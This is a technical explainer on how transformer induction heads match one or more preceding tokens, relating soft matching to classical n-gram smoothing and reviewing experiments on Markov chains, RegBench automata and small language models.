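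The oldest token received the greatest weight, which the MLP needs to pick it out. This fits the proposed mechanism, but the maps can't confirm that the MLP rebuilds u, because they show only where heads attend. Order 3 is also too low to settle the question, since the limit on two-layer attention-only models starts at order 4. A stronger test would be to look for u in the MLP's output vectors, preferably in a model trained on longer matches.

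*What One Cannot, Two Can* proves that gradient descent finds an induction head in a simplified version of the single-head model, but only for first-order chains. In the proof, gradient descent trains the first head's position scores, then a single number that sets how sharply the second head attends. The proof assumes that the MLP already works. The theorem doesn't cover the new part of the construction, because with k = 1, v is the previous token and u is the current one, so there are no powers of three to learn and nothing for the MLP to rebuild.

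An appendix analyses higher orders in the version with two first-layer heads. It fixes one head in advance, trains only the other's position scores, and makes strong assumptions about the chains. Under these conditions, the trained head ends up weighting each of the last k tokens equally, at 1/k, and the fixed head has equal weights too. The paper describes the result as a conditional k-gram estimator, but equal weights lose the order of the tokens, so that description can be right only for chains where token order doesn't matter.

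## How full and partial matches are weighted

A matching head that compares k tokens can find many positions where only some of them match. D'Angelo and colleagues derive the head's prediction when these partial matches keep some of the attention. With large match weights, only full matches receive attention, as in plain counting. With moderate weights, the head blends matches of different lengths, much like the smoothing methods of older n-gram models.

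### From attention scores to weighted counts

Once the first-layer lag heads have supplied the preceding tokens, the matching head at the final position T gives each candidate position j the score

$$s_j = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\,[x_{T-r+1} = x_{j-r}].$$

The square bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The term for r = 1 compares the newest token of the prefix, and the term for r = 2 compares the one before it. The softmax makes the attention on position j proportional to $e^{s_j}$. Since the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, each matching token multiplies the position's weight by $e^{\beta_r}$.

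The head then averages the tokens at the candidate positions. With one-hot vectors, that average is already a list of probabilities:

$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}\,[x_j = m]}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{s_j}}.$$

The sums start at position k+1, the first with k tokens before it, and include the final position because its token also follows earlier tokens. The formula is the conditional k-gram estimate with partial matches added at a reduced weight.

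D'Angelo's group used the average directly as the prediction. An ordinary transformer passes its final scores through another softmax, so its later components would have to turn the average into something close to its logarithm.

In the running example, A B C D B E A B, with k = 2 and the same β for both tokens, the weights add up to $e^{2\beta} + e^{\beta} + 4$.

| Next token | Positions | Tokens that agree | Total weight | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
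|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 3 | both | $e^{2\beta}$ | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| E | 6 | newer only | $e^{\beta}$ | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 and 8 | none | 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.03 | under 0.001 |
| A | 7 | none | 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |
| D | 4 | none | 1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.02 | under 0.001 |

At β = 0 the head ignores the prefix and predicts each token by how often it occurs. At β = 5 it is close to plain counting, which gives C a probability of 1.

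For an order-2 chain with independent, uniformly drawn transition probabilities, the best prediction is the Laplace estimate, which gives C one third and every other symbol one sixth. Neither extreme produces this. A β of about 0.52 would lower C to one third but give B 0.23 and A only 0.12. Partial matches can make the head less confident, but they shift probability from C to whichever tokens are common in the sequence.

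### Mixing match lengths

The same prediction can be rewritten as a mixture of n-gram models. Let γ = $e^{\beta}$ − 1, so that a full match on two tokens has the weight

$$e^{2\beta} = (1+\gamma)^2 = 1 + 2\gamma + \gamma^2.$$

The 1 counts the position as one where no token has to agree, the 2γ counts it as a one-token match in two ways (once for each token), and γ² counts it as a two-token match. A position with one agreeing token has the weight 1 + γ, and a position with none has the weight 1. For any k, collecting the terms by the number of tokens required gives

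$$P(m) = \frac{\sum_{i=0}^{k} \gamma^i K_i(m)}{\sum_{i=0}^{k} \gamma^i K_i},$$

where $K_i$ counts, over all choices of i tokens from the prefix, the positions at which all i agree, and $K_i(m)$ counts only the positions that hold m. In the example, $K_0$ is 6, $K_1$ is 3 and $K_2$ is 1.

| Tokens required | Prediction from these matches alone | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
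| 0 | B 1/3, the others 1/6 each | 0.43 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| 1 | C 2/3, E 1/3 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.02 |
| 2 | C 1 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.98 |

Jelinek-Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980, has the same form. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, writes it for a model with two words of context as

$$\lambda P_{\text{trigram}} + (1-\lambda)\,[\mu P_{\text{bigram}} + (1-\mu) P_{\text{unigram}}],$$

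where λ and μ lie between 0 and 1. D'Angelo and colleagues contrast these fixed weights with the head's shares, which change with the counts in each sequence. The contrast is real but smaller than it sounds. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, describe versions of Jelinek-Mercer smoothing in which λ depends on how often the context has occurred. Those versions fit λ to text held back for the purpose, while the head's shares follow from β and the counts alone.

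The way the head's shares respond to the counts has a drawback. They depend on the proportions of full and partial matches, so if a text grows tenfold and the proportions stay the same, the head relies on its full matches no more than before, even though it has ten times as many. Suppose all V symbols are equally common and independent of one another. The share of attention on full matches is then about

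$$\left(\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + V - 1}\right)^k,$$

which doesn't involve the length of the text. With five symbols, k = 2 and β = 2, it is 42%.

A head that is to approach the true probabilities in a long text therefore needs a larger β there. D'Angelo's group derive an approximate value for chains with independent transition probabilities:

$$\beta \approx \ln\frac{q + V - 1}{q - 1}, \qquad q^k = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{n}\,V^{k+1}.$$

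Here n = T − k − 1 is the number of candidate positions before the final one, and α is the constant that the best predictor adds to every count, which is 1 in the Laplace example. For five symbols and k = 2, the formula gives a β of 0.8 for 8 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. With this β, partial matches contribute α per symbol on average. The formula assumes that all contexts are equally common and independent, which the researchers call a coarse approximation. In the eight-token example, C gets a probability of 0.44, still above the ideal one third.

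### When the full prefix has no match

If the seventh token of the example is C instead, the sequence is A B C D B E C B, and its last two tokens, C B, have not occurred together before. No position gets $e^{2\beta}$, so the $\gamma^2$ term vanishes and the one-token matches receive most of the attention without a separate rule.

Katz back-off, published in 1987, has an explicit rule. If a word has followed the full context before, the method uses a slightly reduced count of those occurrences. Otherwise, it drops the oldest word of the context and tries again. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the head as a softened form of this procedure that approaches Katz's rule as β grows, but that comparison needs two qualifications.

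One difference is that Katz's method reduces the counts of words that have followed a context and gives the freed probability to words that haven't, even when the context is familiar. Goodman imagines a training text in which "party on" occurs 20 times, once before "Stan" and never before "Tuesday". Plain counting gives "Stan" a probability of one twentieth, which is far too high, and "Tuesday" zero. At large β, a matching head without a start token also gives nothing to words that haven't followed the context. In the original example, Katz's method would leave some probability for E after A B, and the head would give everything to C.

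The other qualification is that the head counts partial matches that Katz's method ignores. In the changed sequence, Katz's method drops the older C and uses only what followed B, which was C once and E once. The head also finds the B at position 5, which follows C D and so matches the older token, C. With equal match weights, this position ties with the other two. As β grows, C, E and B each approach one third, although B has never followed B in the text.

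The discrepancy disappears if each token's match weight is larger than the sum of the weights for all older tokens, as with 4, 2 and 1 for a three-token prefix. A longer unbroken match ending at the newest token then always scores higher than a shorter one. Scaling up such weights gives Katz's order of preference, but not his discounts.

Exact back-off may not be worth imitating. Goodman reports that methods which use shorter contexts only when the longer one is missing do badly when a count is one or two, because such counts are unreliable and the methods don't use the information that shorter contexts could add. Methods that always mix lengths usually predict better. Counts within a single context are often only one or two, which favours a moderate β over a very large one.

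### Matches with gaps

The match at position 5 is non-contiguous, meaning it skips the newest token. The number of such patterns grows quickly with prefix length. An eight-token prefix has 256 possible patterns of agreement, but only nine are unbroken runs ending at the newest token, counting the empty run. Jelinek-Mercer and Katz smoothing use only those nine.

The n-gram equivalent of partial matching is called skipping. In Goodman's example, the training data contains "Show Stan a good time", and the model must predict the word after "Show John a good". Ordinary back-off shortens the context to "a good", where "time" is not especially likely. A skipping model leaves out the name but keeps "Show", and predicts "time" with much more confidence. A matching head with k = 4 does the same, because three of the four context tokens match.

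Goodman tested skipping, which leaves gaps in the matched context, on business news. It helped a model with two words of context more than one with four, where Goodman did not find the gains encouraging. When training text was scarce, combining several pairs of earlier words helped more than extending the context from two words to four. Many prompts are far shorter than even Goodman's smallest training set, which had 100,000 words, so matches with gaps could plausibly be useful for in-context prediction. However, this evidence comes from counting models and doesn't show that language models use such matches.

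### Pseudo-counts from a start token

Partial matches are one source of smoothing, and the start token can be another. Many language models begin every text with this token, often called BOS (beginning of sequence), and D'Angelo and colleagues show that a matching head can use it to add a constant to every count.

In their construction, the start token's vector has 1/V in every entry, where V is again the number of symbols. Its dot product with any one-hot token is therefore 1/V, so it gets the same score whatever the prefix is. A positional term then raises or lowers that score to a chosen value κ. When the head attends to the start token, it adds an equal amount to every symbol:

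$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/V + \sum_j e^{s_j}\,[x_j = m]}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Setting κ = kβ + ln(αV) makes the start token worth αV full matches. As β grows and the partial matches fade, the prediction becomes

$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha V},$$

where N is the number of full matches and N(m) is the number followed by m. This is additive smoothing, with α pseudo-counts (imaginary observations) for each symbol. With α = 1, it is Laplace smoothing.

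Because the pseudo-counts stay constant while real matches accumulate, their influence fades at the right rate without any change in β. With five symbols, the start token gets 5/6 of the attention when there is one full match and 1/5 when there are 20.

An attention map shows how much attention the start token gets, but the token's value vector determines whether that attention affects the prediction. Elhage's group found heads that attended to the first token when they had no match and then did nothing. In the construction, however, attention to the start token spreads probability evenly over the symbols.

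### Which smoothing suits which data

The best kind of smoothing depends on how the transition probabilities of different contexts are related. D'Angelo and colleagues compare two cases that both use the Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random lists of probabilities.

With an independent prior, the next-token probabilities for each two-token context are drawn separately, so what followed D B carries no information about what will follow A B, even though both end in B. Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Markov to Laplace* why additive smoothing is the best possible predictor here. If you average all possible transition probabilities, weighted by how well they fit the observations, each token's probability equals its observed count plus the Dirichlet parameter, divided by the sum of these values over all tokens. Their two-layer transformers came close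 to this predictor, but a single layer of Mamba, which carries a running state instead of using attention, came closer.

With a hierarchical prior, contexts that share their newest token have similar next-token distributions. The generator first draws a base distribution over the symbols, then a distribution for each single token that varies around the base, and then a distribution for each pair that varies around the one for its newer token. A B and D B both end in B, so the tokens that followed D B now help predict what follows A B.

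Additive smoothing wastes that information. Chen and Goodman illustrate the problem with "burnish the" and "burnish thou". If neither has occurred, additive smoothing gives them the same probability, although "the" is far more common than "thou". They found that it performed poorly on news text. An alternative, which they credit to MacKay and Peto, distributes the pseudo-counts according to the shorter context:

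$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + a\,P_{\text{shorter}}(m)}{N + a},$$

where a is the total number of pseudo-counts. Partial matches in a matching head play a similar role. At β = 2, the one-token and zero-token matches in the running example together add about 0.62 pseudo-counts. C gets 0.34 of them and E gets 0.18, while Laplace smoothing would add one to every symbol.

### What trained models do

D'Angelo and colleagues tested both cases with k = 2 and five symbols. They compared three kinds of two-layer model: their construction with hand-set weights, a simplified (disentangled) transformer trained without MLPs, and a trained standard transformer. Training ran for a million steps, and the loss counted only the prediction after the last token. The researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far each model's predictions were from the true transition probabilities.

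On the independent task without a start token, the construction with β = 100 behaved like plain counting and did badly on short sequences. Using the approximate formula to adjust β to the sequence length brought the construction close to the best possible predictor. The trained models reached similar accuracy and also spread attention over partial matches. Because contexts on this task share no structure, the partial matches only make the prediction less extreme.

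With a start token, both the construction and the trained models came close to the best predictor, even at β = 100. The trained models attended to full matches and the start token. On this task, partial matches therefore added little for a model with access to constant pseudo-counts.

On the hierarchical task, the trained models kept attending to partial matches even though they had a start token. The researchers trained three kinds of model at nine sequence lengths from 32 to 1,024 tokens, and all three performed about equally well. In the construction, training could adjust only $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, so tuning two numbers was enough for it to perform about as well as a standard transformer. This is the strongest evidence that soft matching explains the models' accuracy, because the construction can do only soft matching.

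All three kinds also beat additive smoothing with every constant tested, but this is a modest test because additive smoothing ignores shorter matches. The best possible predictor for the hierarchical task has no simple formula, and the comparison leaves it out. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) also notes this omission. It is therefore unknown how much accuracy soft matching loses on this task.

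The setup also contributed to some of the evidence on attention. The paper displays the weights of a trained model without a start token, but that model's first layer was initialized as two copying heads, so they did not have to emerge in training. When a start token was used, the researchers fixed its vector at an even spread over the symbols. The second layer was free to learn any comparison, so its match weights are more informative.

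Feder and Urbanke separately tested whether transformers fall back on other contexts when those are informative. They trained models on order-1 chains over 64 symbols and examined predictions made when the current token appeared for the first time and so had no earlier match. In one type of chain, all contexts shared an unknown preference for certain symbols. Eight-layer transformers came within 0.015 bits per token of the best predictor, which was built with knowledge of how the chains had been generated. In another type, contexts shared no such preference, and the transformers correctly made almost uniform predictions.

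In the first type, with the most uneven transition probabilities and after 64 tokens, a predictor that used only token frequencies did 0.21 bits worse than the best predictor, while the transformer did about 0.01 bits worse. A matching head also falls back on token frequencies when it has no match, so these larger models probably did something more elaborate. Feder and Urbanke measured only predictions and did not look for the mechanism.

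### When the useful length varies

Each of these chains uses a fixed number of preceding tokens for every prediction, but in a variable-order Markov chain that number depends on the context. Zhou, Tian and Diggavi (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Understanding Transformers’ In-Context Learning...*, give an example with three symbols, a, b and c, where the next symbol depends only on the last one if that is b or c, but on the last two if the last one is a.

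A good predictor then has to infer from the sequence which match length to use for each context. Partial matches are as good as full ones after b, but can mislead after a. Fixed match weights treat the two cases alike because they depend on how many matches of each length exist, not on how well each length has predicted so far.

Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on Markov chains over three symbols in which up to five preceding symbols could matter. They compared the models with context-tree weighting, the best possible predictor for these chains. This method, which comes from data compression, blends predictions from all context lengths according to how well each fits the sequence. Full transformers with two or more layers and eight heads per layer followed it closely over contexts of 1,536 tokens. Attention-only models and a two-layer model with one head per layer did considerably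 worse.

To explain this, Zhou's group built models in which attention supplies the counts for several match lengths and an MLP learns to blend them. Their experiments supported the idea. The exponential weighting in a single matching head can account for smoothing on fixed-order chains, but it is probably only part of the mechanism when the useful match length changes.

### Which weights are best

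On the hierarchical task, training gave the newest token a larger match weight than the older one, as the structure of the data would suggest. Two contexts that share their newest token, such as A B and D B, have distributions that vary around the same one-token distribution, while two that share only their older token generally do not.

In the running example, the full match may need only slightly more weight than the partial match. Suppose the distribution after B is known to be half C and half E, and that it counts as five pseudo-counts, as in D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments. After one observation of C following A B, the best prediction is (1 + 2.5)/6, or 0.58, for C and 0.42 for E, a ratio of 1.4. The matching head gives C the weight $e^{\beta_1+\beta_2}$ and E the weight $e^{\beta_1}$, so their ratio is $e^{\beta_2}$, and a ratio of 1.4 requires a $\beta_2$ of only 0.34. $\beta_1$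 must also be large enough to suppress the four positions that match neither token.

Goodman's results on English support the same conclusion. Among models with four words of context, those that gave the most recent word less importance did worse, and Goodman concluded that that word was by far the most important of the four.

D'Angelo's group offer their explanation of the unequal weights as an interpretation and do not prove that the learned values are optimal. The best match weights are unknown for both priors, even in the simplified model. The group do prove that if the data and the starting weights treat all symbols alike, idealised training preserves this symmetry, so the matching head can only learn to check whether two tokens are the same.

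That result still allows the head to compare any token of the prefix with any token before the candidate, even at a different position. For k = 2, this leaves four possible weights, and the construction uses two of them. The researchers expect training to favour those two because they line up the prefix correctly, but their argument is heuristic. The proof also assumes that symbols are interchangeable, which isn't true of words in ordinary text.

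## Two-token matching in models trained on formal languages

Akyürek and colleagues trained transformers on sequences where no fixed match length is exactly right, unlike sequences from a fixed-order Markov chain. One of their models still developed a head that matches two tokens. The evidence comes from attention maps, probes and comparisons of outputs, so it is less certain how much the models depend on such heads.

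### Learning a language from a few strings

The sequences come from regular languages, which are sets of strings that a finite automaton can generate. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states. Each state allows certain symbols, and producing one moves the automaton to another state.

The researchers' dataset, RegBench, uses a different random automaton for every input. Each automaton has 4 to 12 states and an alphabet of 4 to 18 symbols. Each state allows one to four symbols with equal probability, and each symbol leads to a randomly chosen different state. An input contains 10 to 20 strings from one automaton, separated by a marker. The strings are 1 to 50 symbols long, and each starts from the automaton's start state. An average input has about 380 tokens.

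The model predicts every next symbol. The test automata never occur in training, so the model's only information about a test language comes from the input. Akyürek's group calls this in-context language learning.

A small automaton shows how it differs from a Markov chain. It starts in state 1.

| State | Allowed symbols and where they lead |
|---|---|
| 1 | a to state 2, b to state 3 |
| 2 | c to state 4 |
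| 3 | c to state 1, d to state 4 |
| 4 | e to state 1, f to state 3 |

The automaton can produce the string a c e b d f c a c. This string leaves it in state 4, so the next symbol is e or f with equal probability. The prediction from the earlier text depends on how many tokens must match.

| What has to agree | Successors found | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| The last token, c | e and a | 1/2 each |
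| The last two tokens, a c | e | e with probability 1 |
| The automaton's state, 4 | e and f | 1/2 each |

One-token matching gives half the probability to the symbol a, which state 4 doesn't allow. Two-token matching avoids that mistake but misses f, which came after b d, another route to state 4. Matching by state gives the right answer, but the states are hidden, so a model would have to infer from the symbols that a c and b d lead to the same state.

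Two tokens are often enough to identify the state. An average RegBench automaton has about 8 states, 11 symbols and 2.5 transitions per state, so a given state allows a particular symbol with probability of about 0.23. After one symbol, roughly 7 × 0.23 = 1.6 transitions from other states could also have produced it. The number of alternative routes falls to about 0.4 after two symbols and about 0.1 after three. These rough estimates suggest why a two-token matcher could do well on this task without representing states.

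Akyürek's group compared ten architectures and found that transformers needed the least training data. After training on 2,500 inputs, a transformer's top prediction was a legal symbol 92.6% of the time. No architecture did well with only one layer.

### The circuit in an eight-layer transformer

The researchers looked for the mechanism in a transformer with eight layers and one head per layer. The heads in layers 2 and 3 both attend to the previous token. Together they supply each position with its two preceding tokens, like the plain chain of previous-token heads described earlier. The head in layer 5 then attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the input's last two tokens.

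In the example string, a head like the one in layer 5 would attend from the final `c` to the `e` at position 3, which follows `a c`, but not to the `a` at position 8, which follows `f c`.

The displayed sequence ends in n h, and the head attends to the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of n h, without singling out those that the automaton produced from its current state. This is the most direct evidence against matching by state, because a head that matched by state would skip some of those symbols and attend to others that followed a different prefix.

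The published map covers about 30 positions of one test input, enough to show the pattern but not how consistent it is. Akyürek and colleagues also acknowledge that an attention map alone can't show that the head computes n-gram statistics, so they looked at the model's internal vectors.

### What the probes could read

A probe is a small separate network that learns to read some quantity from a model's vectors. Each n-gram probe received the vector at one position and a possible n-gram, made up of the last n−1 tokens and a candidate next symbol. It was trained to predict how often the candidate had followed those tokens, either as a raw count or as a share of all continuations.

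The probes recovered the proportions for 2-grams and 3-grams more accurately from transformers than from other architectures. For 3-grams, larger transformers generally gave better results. Transformers had no such advantage for raw counts. This difference fits well with a matching head, because averaging the successors gives their proportions but not their number.

Another probe took the vectors from two positions and predicted whether the automaton had been in the same state at both. It too worked best on transformers. By itself, this result would suggest that the models keep track of states.

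Neither result can settle the question, because the two kinds of information overlap. The last two tokens often identify the state, so the second probe could do well by checking whether recent tokens agree. A model that tracked states would also have information about n-gram frequencies, since the state determines which symbols can come next. The paper reports each probe only at its best layer, so the results also don't show whether the frequencies first appear after the matching head in layer 5.

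### Which predictors the models resemble

The researchers then used total variation distance to compare the models' predictions with those of simpler methods. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, so it is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no overlap. In the example above, one-token and two-token matching both give predictions at a distance of 0.5 from the true probabilities.

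Two of the methods are n-gram models that count within the input and fall back on shorter matches when necessary. The 2-gram model matches one token and the 3-gram model matches two. The Baum-Welch algorithm instead tries to reconstruct the automaton. It starts with guessed probabilities for a set of hidden states and repeatedly adjusts them to make the observed strings more likely.

The researchers also trained small neural networks that receive only n-gram statistics from the input and learn how to combine them. One version receives frequencies, another raw counts, and a third only whether each n-gram has occurred. The table gives average distances over the first 100 tokens of the test inputs.

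| Predictor | Distance from 12-layer transformer | Distance from 2-layer transformer | Distance from true language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weighting of n-gram frequencies | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Learned weighting of n-gram occurrence | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 3-gram model | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 2-gram model | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Learned weighting of raw counts | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Baum-Welch | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
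| True language | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0 |

The 12-layer transformer is closest to the network that weights n-gram frequencies. The distance between them is 0.16, not far above the average of 0.11 between transformers of this kind trained from different random initial weights. The transformer could therefore be using much the same statistics, with some form of learned smoothing.

Some of the transformer's resemblance to the weighting network may reflect shared training instead of a shared method. Both trained on thousands of RegBench languages, so both could learn general facts about them, such as that a state allows at most four symbols, whereas the 3-gram model and Baum-Welch use only the current input.

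The paper is also slightly unclear about which statistics the network received. The main text describes overall symbol frequencies and the frequencies of symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the last token and of the last two tokens. A formula in the appendix seems to include three-token matches and leave out the overall frequencies. If the appendix is right, the result is weaker evidence that two-token matches are enough.

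The version that receives only which symbols have occurred does almost as well as the one that receives their frequencies. This is probably because all legal symbols in a RegBench state are equally likely, so which symbols have appeared matters much more than how often. RegBench is therefore not a demanding test of whether a model counts accurately.

Depth affects which n-gram model a transformer resembles. The 2-layer and 4-layer transformers are closer to the 2-gram model, while the 8-layer transformer is closer to the 3-gram model. The 4-layer transformer's distance is 0.19 from the 2-gram model and 0.24 from the 3-gram model. A chain of single heads needs only three layers to match two tokens, so the minimum depth alone doesn't explain why the 4-layer transformer is still closer to the 2-gram model, which matches one token.

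### Could the models be inferring the automaton?

Akyürek's group conclude that transformers succeed at this task by implementing n-gram heads. This is a causal claim, but their analysis of the trained models didn't include ablations or other interventions. Inserting hand-built n-gram layers into models did improve predictions, which shows that such layers are useful but not that ordinary transformers rely on an equivalent.

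The distances are weaker evidence against automaton inference than they appear. A transformer could be using automaton inference and still be at a distance of 0.36 from the true language, because the comparison covers only the first 100 tokens, when many transitions have occurred just a few times or not at all. Every method in the table is at least 0.34 from the true language. Over whole inputs, a transformer trained on the same amount of data averages 0.20. The fairest comparison would be with the best possible predictor, which weights every automaton by how well it fits the text so far, but no one knows how to compute it efficiently.

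The distance of 0.31 from Baum-Welch is evidence that the transformer doesn't use that particular algorithm. The researchers' version needs a hidden state for each pair of automaton states, up to 144, and has to estimate their probabilities from very little text. They improved it by building in the start state and ruling out transitions from a state to itself. But it doesn't use the fact that legal symbols are equally likely, and its predictions are no closer to the truth than the 3-gram model's. A transformer could learn that fact in training and infer automata by a very different method.

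Similar outputs are expected anyway when a language has mostly local structure. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples*, a 2019 paper on extracting automata from neural networks, found that n-gram models were very strong competitors on many languages for this reason. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), n-gram methods that match three to five symbols tended to complete strings from random automata better than large language models, including GPT-5. A model can therefore score well on such tasks without inferring the automaton.

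The attention map is better evidence because it distinguishes between the two accounts at individual positions, and it suggests that the layer-5 head is unlikely to retrieve text by state. However, the three layers after that head could combine its output with other information, for example by learning that two different prefixes have similar continuations. Two-token matching with learned smoothing is the simplest explanation that fits all the results, but the results don't rule out some approximate automaton inference on top of it.

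Inputs for which the two accounts make different predictions would provide a better test. With 12 states and only 4 symbols, the same rough estimate gives about four alternative routes remaining after two symbols, so a two-token match would not reliably identify the state. Researchers could also use a text long enough to establish that a c and b d lead to the same state, but in which f follows only b d. A model that had inferred the state would raise the probability of f after a c, but two-token matching alone would not. A third test would be to switch off the layer-5 head and check whether errors increase mainly where the second token is needed to resolve an ambiguity.

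### Later replications and causal tests

No one seems to have published that ablation for a model trained on RegBench. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses the dataset to compare ways of building transformers. A model that applied the same two layers six times predicted new languages more accurately than an ordinary twelve-layer model. Repeated layers might suit a chain of previous-token heads, but the difference in accuracy isn't enough to show that.

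Work on Markov chains provides evidence for the two-token matching circuit. D'Angelo and colleagues found two-token matching in trained models, which shows that it can arise on another task, though with parallel lag heads instead of a chain of heads. Edelman and colleagues found that attention-only transformers with three heads per layer eventually reached the best possible in-context 3-gram predictions. Neither result helps to rule out automaton inference, because the last two tokens of an order-2 Markov chain are its state, so two-token matching and automaton inference lead to the same prediction.

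*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that 13 heads in pretrained language models attend more strongly to tokens that follow a two-token match than to those that follow a one-token match, some by a factor of about ten. The comparison adjusts for distance in the text, but it too is correlational, since it involves no ablation. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating all the induction heads at once reduced two small Qwen2.5 models to chance on synthetic sequences, but this doesn't isolate the contribution of two-token matching.

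The closest causal test of whether models use n-gram statistics or infer hidden states is in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* by Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026). They gave pretrained language models sequences from hidden Markov models, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces the visible symbols. This problem is closely related to RegBench, whose automata can be rewritten in this form.

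Across 12 models and 75 types of sequence, no single algorithm matched the models' predictions everywhere. Dai's group ruled out Baum-Welch because it did well on short contexts, while the language models improved gradually. The group's hidden Markov models had only four hidden states, which suggests that Baum-Welch did poorly on RegBench partly because it had to fit many more states there.

The researchers then used probes to find several candidate quantities in the vectors of Qwen3-1.7B, a 28-layer language model. To test which of them affected its predictions, they ran the model on one sequence and replaced part of its internal vector at one position with information from another sequence. If the model used that information, its prediction should have moved towards the one that fit the other sequence.

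When the last symbol nearly revealed the hidden state, replacing the 2-gram information changed the predictions as expected. When prediction required a longer history, probes could still easily decode the 2-gram information, but replacing it had almost no effect. The most effective replacement here was the prediction of a regression on the last four symbols, which the researchers class as a soft n-gram method. They conclude that the models rely on statistics from a short window of recent symbols instead of optimal inference about the hidden state.

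Probes could also read the best possible estimate of the hidden state from the first few layers, but replacing the whole vector at that position in those layers didn't redirect the prediction. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, the estimate was readable but replacements failed throughout. Being able to read information from a model doesn't show that the model uses it, so the RegBench probes can't establish whether a transformer uses n-gram frequencies or automaton states.

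Dai and colleagues' result favours short-window statistics, but it doesn't show that n-gram heads compute them. The interventions acted on whole layers, and the regression adds a separate contribution from each of the last four symbols without requiring any of them to match jointly. The regression's output is also a prediction of the next symbol, so replacing it could change the model's answer regardless of how the model reached it.

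## Long-prefix and short-prefix heads in small language models

In two small language models trained on ordinary text, researchers tested what individual induction heads match by changing the heads' inputs or the text. In a two-layer model at Redwood Research, a one-token match explained only about a third of the induction heads' effect, and including earlier tokens improved the explanation. In GPT-2 small, one induction head mostly responds to matches of two or more tokens, while another in the same layer responds to a single-token match.

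### Testing the one-token account

The Redwood model has two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Its heads are numbered by layer and position, both counted from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head of the second layer. The researchers used attention maps to pick out head 0.0 as the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. In the simple one-token circuit, the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token, their keys only on what head 0.0 writes, and their values only on the token at the attended position.

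Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood, tests a hypothesis about a model by feeding material from an unrelated text into every connection that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. The model's predictions should then stay the same. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of model with a simpler version of the method, called path patching. It separates the model into paths, each leading from an input token through particular heads to the output, so that the same head can receive the real text along one path and unrelated text along another.

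Both methods give each hypothesis a percentage score. A hypothesis gets 0% if it does no better than feeding the induction heads only unrelated text, and 100% if the loss equals the original model's.

| What the induction heads may use | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| The simple one-token circuit | 35% | 28.2% |
| The same tokens, also as transformed by other first-layer heads | 62% | 48.6% |
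| Several recent tokens, for queries and keys | 76% | 55.2% |
| The possible successor itself, for the keys of head 1.5 | – | 73.5% |

The two columns are not directly comparable. The causal scrubbing test used only positions where induction often helps with the current token, and it compared average losses. The average loss was 0.160 for the original model and 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated input, so the percentages are shares of this 0.053 gap.

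Path patching covered all positions in 100,000 excerpts and averaged the absolute changes in loss. Using absolute changes is stricter, because a better prediction in one place can't cancel out a worse one elsewhere. One excerpt mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", so weakening induction improved its prediction of "Jazz". Path patching counts that improvement as something the hypothesis failed to explain.

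### What the older tokens added

The simple circuit did worst on the queries. Restricting only the queries to the current token's original vector gave 51% with causal scrubbing and 48.7% with path patching. Much of this shortfall was unrelated to longer matches. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position and write a transformed copy of the current token, which the induction heads apparently use too. Including that copy in the queries raised the figures to 76% and 72.6%.

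Head 0.6 attends to several recent tokens, so it could supply the information needed for a longer match. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues next let the queries use the last three tokens and the keys use the three tokens before the possible successor, which is enough for a three-token match. The share rose by 6.6 points, to 55.2%. Three tokens was the shortest window that worked well.

The corresponding gain with causal scrubbing was 14 points, but the key window in that test included the possible successor as well as the two tokens before it. The gain therefore reflects both a longer match and information about the successor itself.

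Information about the successor mattered more than the longer window. Letting the keys of head 1.5 use the possible successor added another 18.3 points. Goldowsky-Dill's group propose that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting, attending to earlier tokens that are generally likely to recur, such as unusual names, regardless of what came before them.

A breakdown that appears to cover only head 1.5 gives some support to this idea. The three-token window explained about 76% of the effect where induction helps, but only 46% on repeats of uncommon tokens. However, it explained just 44% across the whole text, so the low share was not specific to repeated tokens.

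These gains depend on the order of the steps, and adding paths tends to raise the share anyway, since allowing every path gives 100% by definition. Path patching also identifies which tokens matter, but not what the head does with them. A head with a three-token window could be matching all three tokens or using the older ones in some other way. Adam Scherlis's estimate for two-token matches, published alongside the paper by Olsson and colleagues, is more specific on this point because it includes only exact matches.

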